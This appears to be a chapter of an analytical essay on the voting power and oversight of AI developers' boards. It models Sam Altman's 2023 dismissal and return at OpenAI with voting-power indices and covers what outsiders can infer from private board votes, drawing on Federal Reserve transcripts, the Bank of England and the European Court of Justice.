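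Outside reviewers can also investigate after an incident. In August 2026, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the Hugging Face attack on the same day that OpenAI published its technical report. Readers can compare the two accounts, but both appeared more than a month after the attack, so they could influence only later decisions.

A company can use both kinds of panel. In the example above, if the staff panel and the outside panel with limited access worked independently, at least one would give a warning in 70% of cases. They would do much worse if both relied on the same report and its writers had left out the flaw.

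## Influence without a vote: the dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday, November 17, 2023, and agreed the following Tuesday to take him back. In between, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave. Only one of them, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, sat on the board. The others, like the members of an advisory panel, had no vote, so an index of voting power assigns them a power of zero.

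### Six directors and four votes

Three of the six directors were co-founders: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner of Georgetown University and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, did not work for OpenAI. A majority of the directors could add or remove board members, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of the dismissal, so removing Altman took four votes.

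If the three outside directors vote as a bloc, they are decisive whenever at least one co-founder votes yes. This happens in seven cases out of eight if the co-founders vote independently, so the bloc's power is 0.875. The bloc can veto any motion but needs at least one co-founder's vote to pass it. Each co-founder has a power of 0.125, because a co-founder's vote changes the result only when the bloc votes yes and the other two co-founders vote no.

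Those figures assume that nobody knows what the directors want. Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to vote to dismiss Altman, and once they lost their seats, fewer votes were needed.

| Situation | Votes needed | Power of the outside directors as a bloc | Sutskever's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about anyone's position | 4 of 6 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Altman and Brockman certain to vote no | 4 of 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
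| Altman and Brockman no longer directors | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0 |

The three outside directors supported the dismissal, so Sutskever's vote settled the matter. After it passed, those three could decide everything without him. That is why his change of sides on Monday did not bring Altman back.

Sutskever had been considering the dismissal for at least a year. He spent about that long gathering evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), which covers his testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. In an earlier deposition, he said he had been waiting until a majority of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. In early 2023 the board had nine members, so a dismissal needed five votes. Three directors then left for separate reasons, which reduced the board to six members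 and the required votes to four.

The four had not been allies for long. Sutskever testified that at one point that autumn he had supported asking Toner to leave the board, after she published an article he thought praised Anthropic.

### Acting without a meeting

The bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) would have let four of the six directors act without warning the other two. Under them, the directors are also the corporation's members, and a majority of the members can remove a director in writing, without a meeting or notice. The board itself can act in writing only if every director consents, and all directors must get at least 48 hours' notice of a special meeting.

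The four could therefore have removed Altman and Brockman as directors first. As the entire remaining board, they could then have dismissed Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. This reconstruction relies on the text of January 2016, and OpenAI had changed at least one clause, the limit of seven directors, by 2023. But it is consistent with Brockman's account. He did not know that his fellow directors were going to meet, although a chair usually decides when a board meets (Fortune, 2023). They removed him from the board shortly after dismissing Altman.

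Giving notice would have left the quota at four but given Altman two days to change a director's mind. With exactly four votes for removal, losing one would have produced a three-three tie and left him in his job. If Altman had a 10% chance of persuading each of the four, independently of the others, the chance that all four kept their position would have been 66%. If he had a 25% chance with each, it would have been 32%.

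Sutskever took this danger seriously. At the board's request, he had prepared a 52-page document on Altman's behaviour, according to CTech. He sent it only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email. He testified that he had expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions if Altman learned of them.

### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday the directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no details. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned.

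On Saturday the directors were already discussing Altman's return. By Sutskever's account, they also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He said he disliked the idea and the others were more open to it. A merger might have given the company new leaders whom some staff would follow, but practical obstacles quickly ended the talks.

On Sunday evening the directors refused to let Altman join their meeting and chose another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces the texts that Altman and Murati exchanged that day. When Altman asked whether staff should send the board a letter, Murati replied that it wouldn't matter because the directors did not care if everyone quit. Around midnight, Altman proposed a petition in which everyone would say they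 were leaving. Microsoft had meanwhile committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to join them.

About 500 people had signed the letter when it became public on Monday, and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) puts the total at 747 of 770 by the end of the day. The signers demanded that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Data Center Dynamics quotes the letter as saying that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees". Sutskever also signed, after publicly apologising for his part in the dismissal.

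The 97% signing rate is weaker evidence of unity than it appears. The signers wrote only that they "may choose to resign", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Associated Press (2023) could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Colleagues could see who had signed, and Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. A secret ballot might have produced a smaller majority, but probably still a large one, because about 500 people had signed before the result looked certain.

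Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a share purchase that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would let employees sell some of their shares. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, which gave employees a reason to want Altman back. But they also had a reason not to resign, because their shares would lose most of their value if everyone left. Microsoft's offer of jobs reduced what they would lose by leaving and made their threat to resign more believable.

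By Tuesday the two sides were negotiating over who would join the board. Internal Tech Emails' *OpenAI x Microsoft* reproduces a group chat in which Altman asked Microsoft's executives whether they would accept Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, as a director. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said no, and his technology chief, Kevin Scott, called her a "strong no". Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann instead. She joined the board four months later, and Greene did not join. Altman had given Microsoft something close to a veto over his own proposals, even though the company could not vote on any director and later received only an observer's seat.

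The final terms were a compromise. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board and accepted an investigation into his conduct. In March 2024 the investigation concluded that his behaviour had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

The directors' formal power helps explain why the staff did not get everything they demanded. Under the 2016 bylaws, only the members could elect new directors, and the members were the directors themselves. Employees could put heavy pressure on the four to accept a deal, but they could not appoint a board without them.

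### The threat as a second stage

A static index measures power in a single vote under fixed rules, and the employees had no part in that vote. A two-stage model can represent what they did. The board first dismisses the chief executive. The staff then threaten to leave, and the directors decide whether to reverse the dismissal.

Suppose the three outside directors each estimate how much good the dismissal does the company, and their estimates are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Let x be the damage they expect from the threat on the same scale, calculated as the probability that the staff will leave multiplied by the harm if they do. A director switches when x is greater than his or her estimate, which happens with probability x.

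A reversal needs three of the four remaining votes. If Sutskever supports it, at least two of the three outside directors must switch, which has probability 3x² − 2x³. If he opposes it, all three must switch, which has probability x³.

| Expected damage (x) | Chance of reversal if Sutskever supports it | Chance of reversal if Sutskever opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 2% |
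| 0.5 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 84% | 42% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

In this model, the directors never reverse themselves without a threat. The employees' power, measured as how much their threat changes the probability that the chief executive returns, therefore equals the chance of reversal. With Sutskever on their side and x at 0.75, that power is 0.84.

Microsoft's offer increased x by making the staff more likely to leave. If it raised x from 0.5 to 0.75, the chance of reversal rose from 50% to 84%. Sutskever's change of side could not change the outcome if the other three directors stayed united, but if they decided separately, his support would double the chance of reversal at x = 0.75.

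No single signature had this effect. If losing half the staff would have been enough to ruin the company, more than 350 signers could have withdrawn and the rest could still have ruined it by leaving. Employees were powerful only as a group, and the letter showed each of them how many others were ready to leave.

A threat has no effect on directors who do not mind the threatened outcome. The signers complained that the board had called the company's destruction consistent with its mission, and Sutskever attributed a similar remark to Toner. As directors of a charity, board members could sincerely hold that view, since their duty was to OpenAI's mission, not its survival. For a director who did, x would be zero no matter how many people signed. But a new board needed three of four votes, so at least two of the outside directors must have agreed to the final terms. Either they cared more about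 the company's survival than Murati thought, or they agreed for another reason, such as the lawsuits investors were considering.

### What never comes to a vote

The employees' power was easy to see because they had to use it. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that researchers who study only open decisions miss much of the power in an organisation, because people also have power if they can keep a question from being raised. Their example is a professor who resolves to attack a university policy at a faculty meeting but stays silent, perhaps for fear of seeming disloyal or of finding no support.

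Sutskever's year of waiting is a similar case. He testified that he had not been planning a dismissal during that time, because it did not seem feasible. A complete record of the board's votes up to October 2023 would have shown no opposition to keeping Altman, although Sutskever, the chief scientist, wanted him gone. Altman's apparent support on the larger board protected him without anyone casting a vote. Sutskever may have misjudged that support, since Shivon Zilis, one of the directors who left, testified that she too had raised concerns about Altman.

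Control over information works similarly, because directors cannot call a vote on something they don't know about. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Executives can also mislead one another. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts Murati's testimony that Altman wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. An executive who believed this would have had no reason to bring the model to the safety board, so its members would have had no say.

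Murati had no vote, but she helped bring about the dismissal by giving Sutskever information. Most or all of the screenshots in his document came from her, and he testified that he believed what she told him and did not check it with the other people involved. She then tried to reverse the dismissal.

People also hold back because they expect a reaction. Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974) discusses Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago controlled its pollution in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did not do so until 1962. The company hardly had to campaign, because people in Gary could guess what it might do. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, the directors failed to anticipate the employees' reaction. Sutskever said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Had he foreseen a letter with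 747 signatures, he might never have voted for the dismissal, and the employees would have protected Altman without writing it.

Lukes thought that the most effective use of power was to shape what people want, so that they never have a grievance. It is hard to show that this has happened, because we would need to know what they would otherwise have wanted. Some employees may have signed because they had come to see Altman and the company as inseparable. But this explanation does not fit Murati, who knew much of the evidence against him. She testified that he had at times been deceptive and had created "chaos", but that she still wanted him to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

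### A measure that includes strategy

The economists Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén proposed a way to measure such power in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004). An analyst first models the whole decision as a game, including who makes proposals, who can reject them and what happens after a rejection, and works out what the participants will do. A participant's power is how much the final outcome changes when that participant's preferences change slightly. Averaging this over all the preferences the participants might have gives an a priori measure, and the traditional indices are special cases of it.

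Suppose five directors must decide how many weeks to test a model, and their preferred periods are 1, 2, 4, 6 and 12 weeks. The chief executive has no vote and wants no further testing, but is the only person who can make a proposal. If a majority of the directors doesn't accept the proposal, a default period applies.

If the default is 12 weeks, the chief executive can propose immediate release. The director who prefers four weeks accepts, because zero weeks is closer to four than 12 is, and so do the two who want less testing. The chief executive gets what he wants. If he wanted one week of tests instead, he would get that too, so his power is 1 even though he has no vote. A small change in any one director's preference would not change the outcome.

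If the default is six weeks, the director who prefers four will accept nothing shorter than two, so the chief executive proposes two. If that director preferred five weeks, the shortest acceptable period would rise to four. The outcome now moves two weeks for each week that this director's preference moves, and a small change in the chief executive's preference has no effect. He still gets a result closer to his wishes than the four weeks the directors would have chosen on their own. He would score highly on a measure of success in both cases, but his power on Napel and Widgrén's measure depends on the default.

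The same approach gives OpenAI's employees a power above zero. If every value of x from 0 to 1 is equally likely, their power in the two-stage model averages 0.5 with Sutskever's support and 0.25 if he opposes them. A different distribution of x could change these averages. Few companies' employees could do as much damage by leaving, or find a single employer within a weekend that was willing to hire all of them.

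The drawback of this flexibility is that an analyst has to decide which players to include in the game. Two analysts can agree on OpenAI's bylaws and calculate the same Penrose-Banzhaf figures, but get different strategic measures if only one of them includes Microsoft, Thrive Capital or rival employers.

### Staff power or a poorly prepared board

On one reading of the episode, a board's formal power means little against people who control a company's money and labour. Verfassungsblog (2026) attributes the directors' resignation to pressure from Microsoft and concludes that governance mechanisms can restrain the profit motive only to a limited extent.

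Microsoft's role is hard to separate from the employees'. Nadella promised to support Altman whether he returned to OpenAI or worked at Microsoft, so the company stood to benefit either way. Its offer to the staff would have had no effect if they had been content to stay. The staff also had other places to go. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, describes Nadella and Marc Benioff of Salesforce as leading the pursuit of OpenAI's employees, and Benioff offered to match their salaries. But only Microsoft offered to hire everyone together, which let the staff threaten to rebuild the company elsewhere.

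The other reading is that the directors had enough power but used it badly. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* that experts blamed poor governance more than the board's legal advice. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about why Altman was dismissed and called the dismissal "amateur city". Sutskever himself said that an inexperienced board had rushed the process.

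Toner testified that the directors dismissed Altman for "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than for any single cause (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The board did not explain this at the time, so others supplied their own explanations. On Sunday morning, Scott emailed colleagues at Microsoft that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with "his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026). Executives who took the dismissal for a personal quarrel had little reason to support it.

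Both readings are compatible with the two-stage model, because the directors could influence x. If a full explanation on Friday had reduced x from 0.75 to 0.5, the chance of reversal would have fallen from 84% to 50%. It is less clear that an explanation on Monday would have worked. Murati and Sutskever knew the allegations better than any other employees, and by then both wanted Altman back. Sutskever said he had changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed, and Murati feared it would fall apart. Once employees expected their colleagues to leave, even those who distrusted Altman had a reason to support his return.

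Their testimony calls for some caution, because Sutskever's holdings in OpenAI were worth about $7 billion when he testified and both witnesses had founded competing companies since the dismissal. The texts from that weekend are better evidence of what people thought at the time. The trial did not settle who was right about the dismissal. The jury rejected Musk's case, as Poritz and Mekelburg report, but that case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission.

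The second reading also understates how much the narrow majority limited the directors' preparations. To explain the dismissal well, they would have had to interview more employees, choose a successor who supported the decision, and perhaps warn Microsoft. Each conversation could have alerted Altman, and losing one vote would have ended their majority. If the board had had seven members and five had supported the dismissal, they could have lost one vote and still had the four they needed. If Altman had a 25% chance of persuading each supporter, the majority would then have held 63% of the time instead of 32%.

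## What can be inferred when votes are private

Outsiders can rarely work out who voted which way on an AI developer's board, because developers usually announce only the decision. They seldom reveal how many directors were on each side, and almost never name them. OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman was an exception. Outsiders could identify the four of six directors who had voted for it because the other two were Altman and his ally Greg Brockman. Developers do not announce some decisions at all. The public knows that OpenAI's safety committee twice formally requested a delay only because its chair testified about it in a lawsuit.

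### What an outcome or a tally reveals

Suppose a board of nine with a quota of five announces that it has approved a release. The nine directors can vote in 512 ways, and 256 of these lead to approval. If the directors vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, there is a 64% chance that any given director supported the release. If outsiders know that three directors always vote together, there is an 89% chance that those three supported it.

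The quota affects how much an outcome reveals about individual votes. If all nine directors must agree, an approval reveals every vote, but a rejection is compatible with 511 of the 512 voting patterns. In *Analyzing decision records from committees*, Marbach (2021) counts these patterns for the 15-member United Nations Security Council. A resolution can pass in 848 ways and fail in 31,920, so a failure reveals much less than a success.

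A tally narrows down how the directors could have voted but does not show how each one did. If the board approves the release by six votes to three, there are 84 ways to choose the three directors who voted no. All three members of a three-person subgroup voted yes in 20 of these, two did in 45, one did in 18, and none did in one. The tally cannot establish that the three are a bloc, but if outsiders already know that they are, only the 21 patterns in which all three voted the same way remain, and the bloc was on the winning side in 20 of them. In those 20 it was also decisive, because the release would have had only three votes without it.

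The table gives the probability of each result, whichever side wins, under three assumptions about the board.

| Result | All nine vote independently | Three of the nine form a bloc | A common opinion sways all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 49% | 33% | 20% |
| 6–3 | 33% | 33% | 20% |
| 7–2 | 14% | 23% | 20% |
| 8–1 | 4% | 9% | 20% |
| 9–0 | 0.4% | 2% | 20% |

A 6–3 vote is exactly as likely with a bloc of three as without one, so it isn't evidence for or against a bloc. A long run of lopsided results would be evidence against independent voting, but a shared opinion produces them even more often than a bloc does. Someone who saw only the tallies could easily think one faction controlled the board when all nine directors had simply read the same alarming report.

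A unanimous result shows how every director voted, but not who persuaded whom. On a board of nine, all the directors may have agreed from the start, or three may have persuaded the other six the evening before.

### Winning without making a difference

Even with a complete list of votes, counting only how often a subgroup wins can mislead. A subgroup wins every vote in which it is decisive, but it also wins some in which it isn't, because enough other members already agree with it. If the other members vote independently by coin toss, the subgroup wins half of the votes in which it isn't decisive. On the nine-member board, a single director therefore wins 64% of votes and a bloc of three wins 89%.

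When directors see the same evidence, this relationship no longer holds. Suppose each of the nine has a 90% chance of voting the way the test results point. A single director then wins 90% of votes, slightly more than the bloc of three did, but is decisive in fewer than one vote in 200. Even a director with no power can win as often as the bloc of three. If five directors vote as a bloc, they control the board, and another director who agrees with them 89% of the time wins 89% of the time.

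A member who always votes yes is also hard to distinguish from one with power. In the German Pirate Party's online votes, Kling and colleagues found 160 members who had voted yes every time. On a board that passes 95% of its motions, a director who always voted yes would be on the winning side 95% of the time, even with no influence over colleagues.

To measure a subgroup's power in past votes, an analyst has to check whether each outcome would have changed if the subgroup had voted the other way. Suppose three directors won 18 of 20 divided votes. They might have been decisive in 16 of them and won half of the other four. Or they might have been decisive in only two and, in 16 more, agreed with other directors who already had a majority. Their success rate is 90% in both cases, and the analyst can tell the cases apart only by knowing how the other directors voted.

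This check still leaves out persuasion. If one of the three convinced two colleagues before the meeting, the calculation counts those colleagues' votes as part of a majority that existed without the subgroup, and so understates the subgroup's influence.

### How many votes would be enough

Suppose an outsider learned which side a director took in each vote and wanted to know whether that director voted independently or as part of a bloc of three. If the other directors vote independently, 20 votes are enough for a reasonable test, in which the outsider infers a bloc if the director was on the winning side at least 17 times. A director voting independently would win that often about 3% of the time, while a member of a bloc would do so 83% of the time. An outsider who had only the tallies, and compared the share of 5–4 results with the share expected from independent voting, would need about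 55 votes for a similar test.

Few boards at AI developers are likely to produce 20 such votes before their membership changes. The only public count for OpenAI's safety committee is two formal requests between September 2024, when it gained the authority to delay a launch, and May 2026. At that rate, 20 would take almost 17 years. Even those two may not have been contested, since the committee might have been unanimous both times. Two new directors joined the foundation's board in July 2026, so votes before and after that change were cast by different groups of directors.

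Shared evidence makes the statistical test impractical. If every director has a 90% chance of following the test results, and the bloc does too, a director acting alone is on the winning side in 90.0% of votes and the bloc in 91.1%. Telling these rates apart with similar reliability would take about 4,200 votes. If a bloc and a powerless director had exactly the same success rate, no number of votes would distinguish them.

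An outsider could infer a subgroup's power from fewer votes by choosing those in which directors abandoned views they had expressed separately, but private voting makes those votes hard to identify.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, is the best-studied case of a closed committee whose debates later became public. Its 19 members are seven governors based in Washington and the twelve presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks. All the governors vote, but only five of the presidents do at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to prepare the minutes, and members believed that only the minutes survived. In October 1993 most of them learned that the archives also held typed transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish the old transcripts and later decided to publish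 new ones too, with a delay of five years. Researchers can therefore compare debates that members thought were private with debates they expected to become public.

The transcripts show that formal votes understate disagreement. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, coded whether members agreed with the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed at meetings from 1989 to 1997. In her corrected figures, voting members argued against his proposal 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3%, but the official rate of dissent was 7.5%. She suggests that members with small objections might have spoken up but voted yes, perhaps to protect the institution or to support a chairman who had to defend the decision in Congress. Meade also cites research that found a much larger gap on the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, when the rate of dissent was 40% in the justices' private conference votes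 and 9% in their published decisions.

*How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes the committee's public unity to its internal dynamics, in which the chair is uniquely powerful. It also argues that members with a reputation for being tough or soft on inflation often differ mainly in their beliefs about how many jobs would be lost by reducing it. Directors who repeatedly split over releasing models may similarly have the same priorities but different beliefs about how dangerous the models are. Their voting record alone would not distinguish this from a difference in priorities.

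Disagreement fell after 1993. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) used Meade's data to count dissents by voting members in the 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992 and the 32 from 1994 to 1997. The figures below for regional presidents are the paper's totals minus the governors' dissents.

| Dissents by voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors, in discussion | 17 | 5 | −71% |
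| Regional presidents, in discussion | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Governors, in the formal vote | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Regional presidents, in the formal vote | 19 | 11 | −42% |

Across both periods, members argued against Greenspan's proposed rate 75 times, then voted for it in 43 of those cases. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) attribute the decline in spoken disagreement to members' concern for their careers, which makes them more reluctant to disagree when outsiders will read what they said.

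Swank and colleagues suggest instead that the real debate moved outside the meetings. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan visited the governors before meetings to secure their votes and later used a board meeting the day before for the same purpose. The regional presidents did not take part in these discussions. This fits the table, in which the governors' dissents fell much more than the presidents'. Interest rates could also have become less controversial. However, Swank and colleagues point out that the committee changed rates twice as often in the second period and sometimes raised them against the wishes of the Clinton administration.

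Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, object that a plain comparison of the two periods attributes the effects of every change in the economy to the transcripts. They compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings, on the theory that newer members had more of a reputation to build. They used software to count statements, questions and numbers, and to sort the words into topics. After 1993, in the part of the meeting devoted to interest rates, newcomers' statements fell by 34% of the pre-1993 average and their questions by 52%, relative to colleagues with 20 more years' experience. Newcomers also kept to fewer topics and used language that the software associated less with dissent. This last result is weaker, because the researchers found no significant effect when they used Meade's coding of dissent directly.

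Publication also had a good effect. In the earlier part of the meeting, where members describe the state of the economy, the newcomers used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics, as if they had prepared more thoroughly. Their topics became better predictors of what Greenspan and the others discussed afterwards. Hansen and colleagues conclude that this gain was at least as important as the loss from conformity. They doubt that private meetings explain their results, which became stronger when they left out the governors.

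If an AI developer began publishing transcripts of its board meetings, directors might prepare better and disagree less openly. A drop in recorded dissent would not show that the board had become more united. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay in publishing transcripts did not prevent these changes there, so a company could not count on a delay to keep its directors candid.

### Comparing who takes part with what is decided

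Researchers can compare subgroups directly at the Bank of England because it publishes each member's vote on interest rates. Five of the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee are the bank's own senior officials, and the other four are outside experts. The five officials can outvote the outsiders when they vote together, but they sometimes split. In August 2005 one official, Charles Bean, joined the four outsiders in voting to cut rates, and they defeated the governor, Mervyn King, by five votes to four. Meade puts the committee's rate of dissent at about 17%, more than twice the American committee's. The outsiders have dissented more often than the officials, usually in favour of lower rates.

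If the bank had published only the decision to cut rates, outsiders could not have known that the officials had split. However, researchers can learn something from outcomes alone when different people vote at different times. Voting rights at the Federal Reserve rotate among the regional presidents every year, although all of them attend every meeting. Fos and Xu (2023) studied 472 meetings between 1969 and 2019 and found that economic conditions in a president's district affected interest rates only in the years when that president had a vote. This is strong evidence that the vote itself matters, since the presidents could argue for their districts even in years when they had no vote.

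The European Court of Justice never publishes votes or dissenting opinions, but chambers of three or five judges, in many combinations, decide most of its roughly 1,000 cases a year. Suppose a chamber of judges A, B and C rules for closer European integration in 40% of cases, and a chamber of A, B and D does so in 60% of similar cases. The third judge's vote decides the outcome only when A and B disagree. If they disagree half the time, D must favour integration 40 percentage points more often than C in those cases to produce the 20-point difference.

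Political scientists have used a more elaborate version of this reasoning to estimate the judges' positions from the court's collective judgments. The estimates show that secret voting had hidden a division between supporters and sceptics of European integration. Many scholars had assumed that all the judges wanted to expand the European Union's authority. The estimates also show that the judges' positions are predictable from the preferences of the governments that appointed them.

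This method requires many decisions made by changing combinations of members, and AI developers don't have such a record. Marbach shows that if a committee's membership is constant, researchers cannot infer differences between individual members from its outcomes, however many decisions it makes. They can infer what influences members in general. To test this, he took 85 abortion rulings by American state supreme courts and deleted the judges' 605 votes. Earlier research had found that judges who faced nonpartisan elections were more likely to rule in line with public opinion. Using only the outcomes, Marbach's model still estimated a 0.9 probability of such an effect, although its estimates were less precise. Restoring a random quarter of the votes brought some estimates much closer to those from the full record.

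An analyst with a long list of a board's release decisions might therefore discover that its directors become more cautious after an accident, but not which directors do. Even that inference requires knowing the quota. If each of nine directors independently supports a release 75% of the time, the board approves 95% of releases with a quota of five and 60% with a quota of seven. A board with the higher quota would look much more cautious, though its directors are equally willing to release.

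### Records that could replace a public vote

Minutes are the most obvious substitute for a public voting record. They usually record each motion and its result, and a director who objects can ask for the objection to be included. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect a company's minutes if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The 2025 law that narrowed the state's definition of a controlling shareholder also limited most such inspections to formal records, including minutes and the materials directors received. These inspection rights cover only some of the relevant bodies. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the foundation, a nonprofit without shareholders, so an investor in OpenAI Group probably could not use them to obtain the committee's minutes.

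Written consents name everyone who agreed, but they are almost useless for detecting blocs. Delaware generally requires directors to be unanimous when they act without a meeting, so a proposal with even one opponent never becomes a written consent. Similarly, Marbach leaves the Security Council's recorded votes on peacekeeping out of his analysis because the council usually votes in public only on resolutions it has already agreed to adopt, and including those votes would bias the results. The consent that gave OpenAI's safety committee its authority would still be worth publishing, because its text would show what the committee may decide.

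Shareholder votes are easier to see. American securities rules require a listed company to publish the number of votes for and against each proposal within four business days of the meeting. At Anthropic, these totals could sometimes reveal whether the founders were divided. Suppose 55% of the votes favour a proposal. The founders' company may have cast its whole 50.1% in favour, in which case fewer than 10% of the Class A votes were in favour. Or the founders may have failed to reach a majority, so their company split its votes in the same proportions as Class A. The second explanation is more likely. If four founders had backed the proposal in private, they would probably also have voted their own Class A shares for it, and any four founders own about 13% of those shares. The totals would not show which founders disagreed.

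Testimony can supply names and reasons, as it did for Altman's dismissal. But it depends on somebody suing, arrives years later, and covers only what the lawyers ask about.

Resignations can provide evidence sooner. Since its listing, Anthropic has had to disclose the circumstances if a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices. A resignation is good evidence that the director had lost an argument, but staying on the board is weak evidence that the director agreed. Suppose a director loses 36% of important votes, resigns after 10% of those defeats, and resigns for unrelated reasons after 1% of victories. A resignation after a vote then raises the probability that the director lost it from 36% to 85%, while staying lowers it only to 34%.

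OpenAI Group must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards its mission, and the first was due in autumn 2026. Not For Private Gain asked the company to explain in the report when and how the safety committee had halted or delayed models, how the committee learned of security incidents, and what directors did when their duties to the two boards conflicted. These accounts would show what the committee achieved as a whole, but little about subgroups unless OpenAI also disclosed which members had taken each side.

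A regulator or auditor with confidential access to the votes could calculate figures that outsiders cannot. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are well placed to do this, since the restructuring agreements provide for regular meetings with the leaders of both OpenAI bodies and let the attorneys general retain experts at the foundation's expense. Neither the frequency nor the content of these meetings is public. An official who saw the named votes could publish the number of divided votes, how often each kind of subgroup won, and how often it was decisive. For the three directors who won 18 of 20 votes, the last figure would show whether they were decisive in 16 votes or in two.

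Aggregates can still expose individual votes on a small committee. If a report says that a committee of five split three to two, and two members have publicly criticised the release, readers will guess how each member voted. Combining several years of votes would make this harder, but would also delay the warning and mix the votes of members who never served together. The official would also have to count delays that never came to a formal vote.

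### Secrecy from the public and from colleagues

When votes are private, a bloc can control a board for years without public scrutiny, because outsiders see only the board's decisions. Directors with business ties to the company never have to explain a pattern in their votes. Closed debate can also affect what the board decides. Swank and colleagues model a committee of three experts who want to appear competent and start out doubtful about a change. The public sees only what they decide. If the right policy is to make the change only when all three find evidence for it, the public can infer from a change that all three agreed, which makes them look competent.

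Suppose half of all experts are able and the other half can only guess. In this model, the public would think a member 64% likely to be able after a change and 46% likely after no change. The members therefore have a reason to make the change even when only two of them favour it. Similarly, a safety committee would have a reason to make the surprising decision, which would be to approve an AI model it initially doubted or halt one it was inclined to approve.

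Hiding directors' votes from one another has the opposite effect on a bloc, because its members can no longer check on one another. Suppose a leader and two followers on the nine-member board promise to vote yes, and one follower secretly votes no. If directors see only the tally, the leader can be certain that a follower broke the promise only when there are fewer than three yes votes. This happens only if all six other directors vote no, which has a 1 in 64 chance if each votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no. If directors see only the outcome, the leader can never be certain.

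Yet the broken promise changes the outcome whenever exactly two of the six others vote yes, which happens 23% of the time. If secrecy led all three members to follow the bloc's line only half the time and otherwise vote at random, the line's power would fall from 0.781 to 0.405.

Defection is easier to detect in a smaller committee. If three members of a committee of five promise to vote yes, the proposal should always pass. If one of them breaks the promise, the proposal fails when the two members who made no promise both vote no, which happens a quarter of the time. The leader, who is one of the three, then knows that at least one of the other two defected.

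Evidence from the European Court of Justice is mixed on whether secret votes also free members from the people who appointed them. According to *Are Judges on Per Curiam Courts Ideological*, a judge who writes the court's opinion can steer a panel towards the outcome their government prefers. But the judge does not have to change course when a new government takes office, because unsigned rulings prevent it from retaliating. *Shaping the Bench* (Hermansen and Naurin, 2023) found that governments nevertheless consider ideology and influence when deciding whether to reappoint a judge, and that secret voting does not protect judges from this.

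Both findings can be right if governments evaluate judges by what they can see, such as who holds influential positions, and not by individual votes. The founders or trustees who choose an AI developer's directors can see more. They may know the directors personally, talk to executives who attended the meeting, or have attended it themselves. A secret ballot would therefore protect these directors less than it protects judges in Luxembourg.

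Secret ballots also suit some board decisions better than others. Directors discuss a release before voting on it, and anyone who argues that a model is unsafe has already revealed their position, so secrecy would most help directors who have doubts but say little. It would also make it harder for directors to prove, after an accident, that they had voted against the release. A board could reduce this problem by letting directors lodge a sealed dissent with an auditor or regulator, who would open it only in an investigation.
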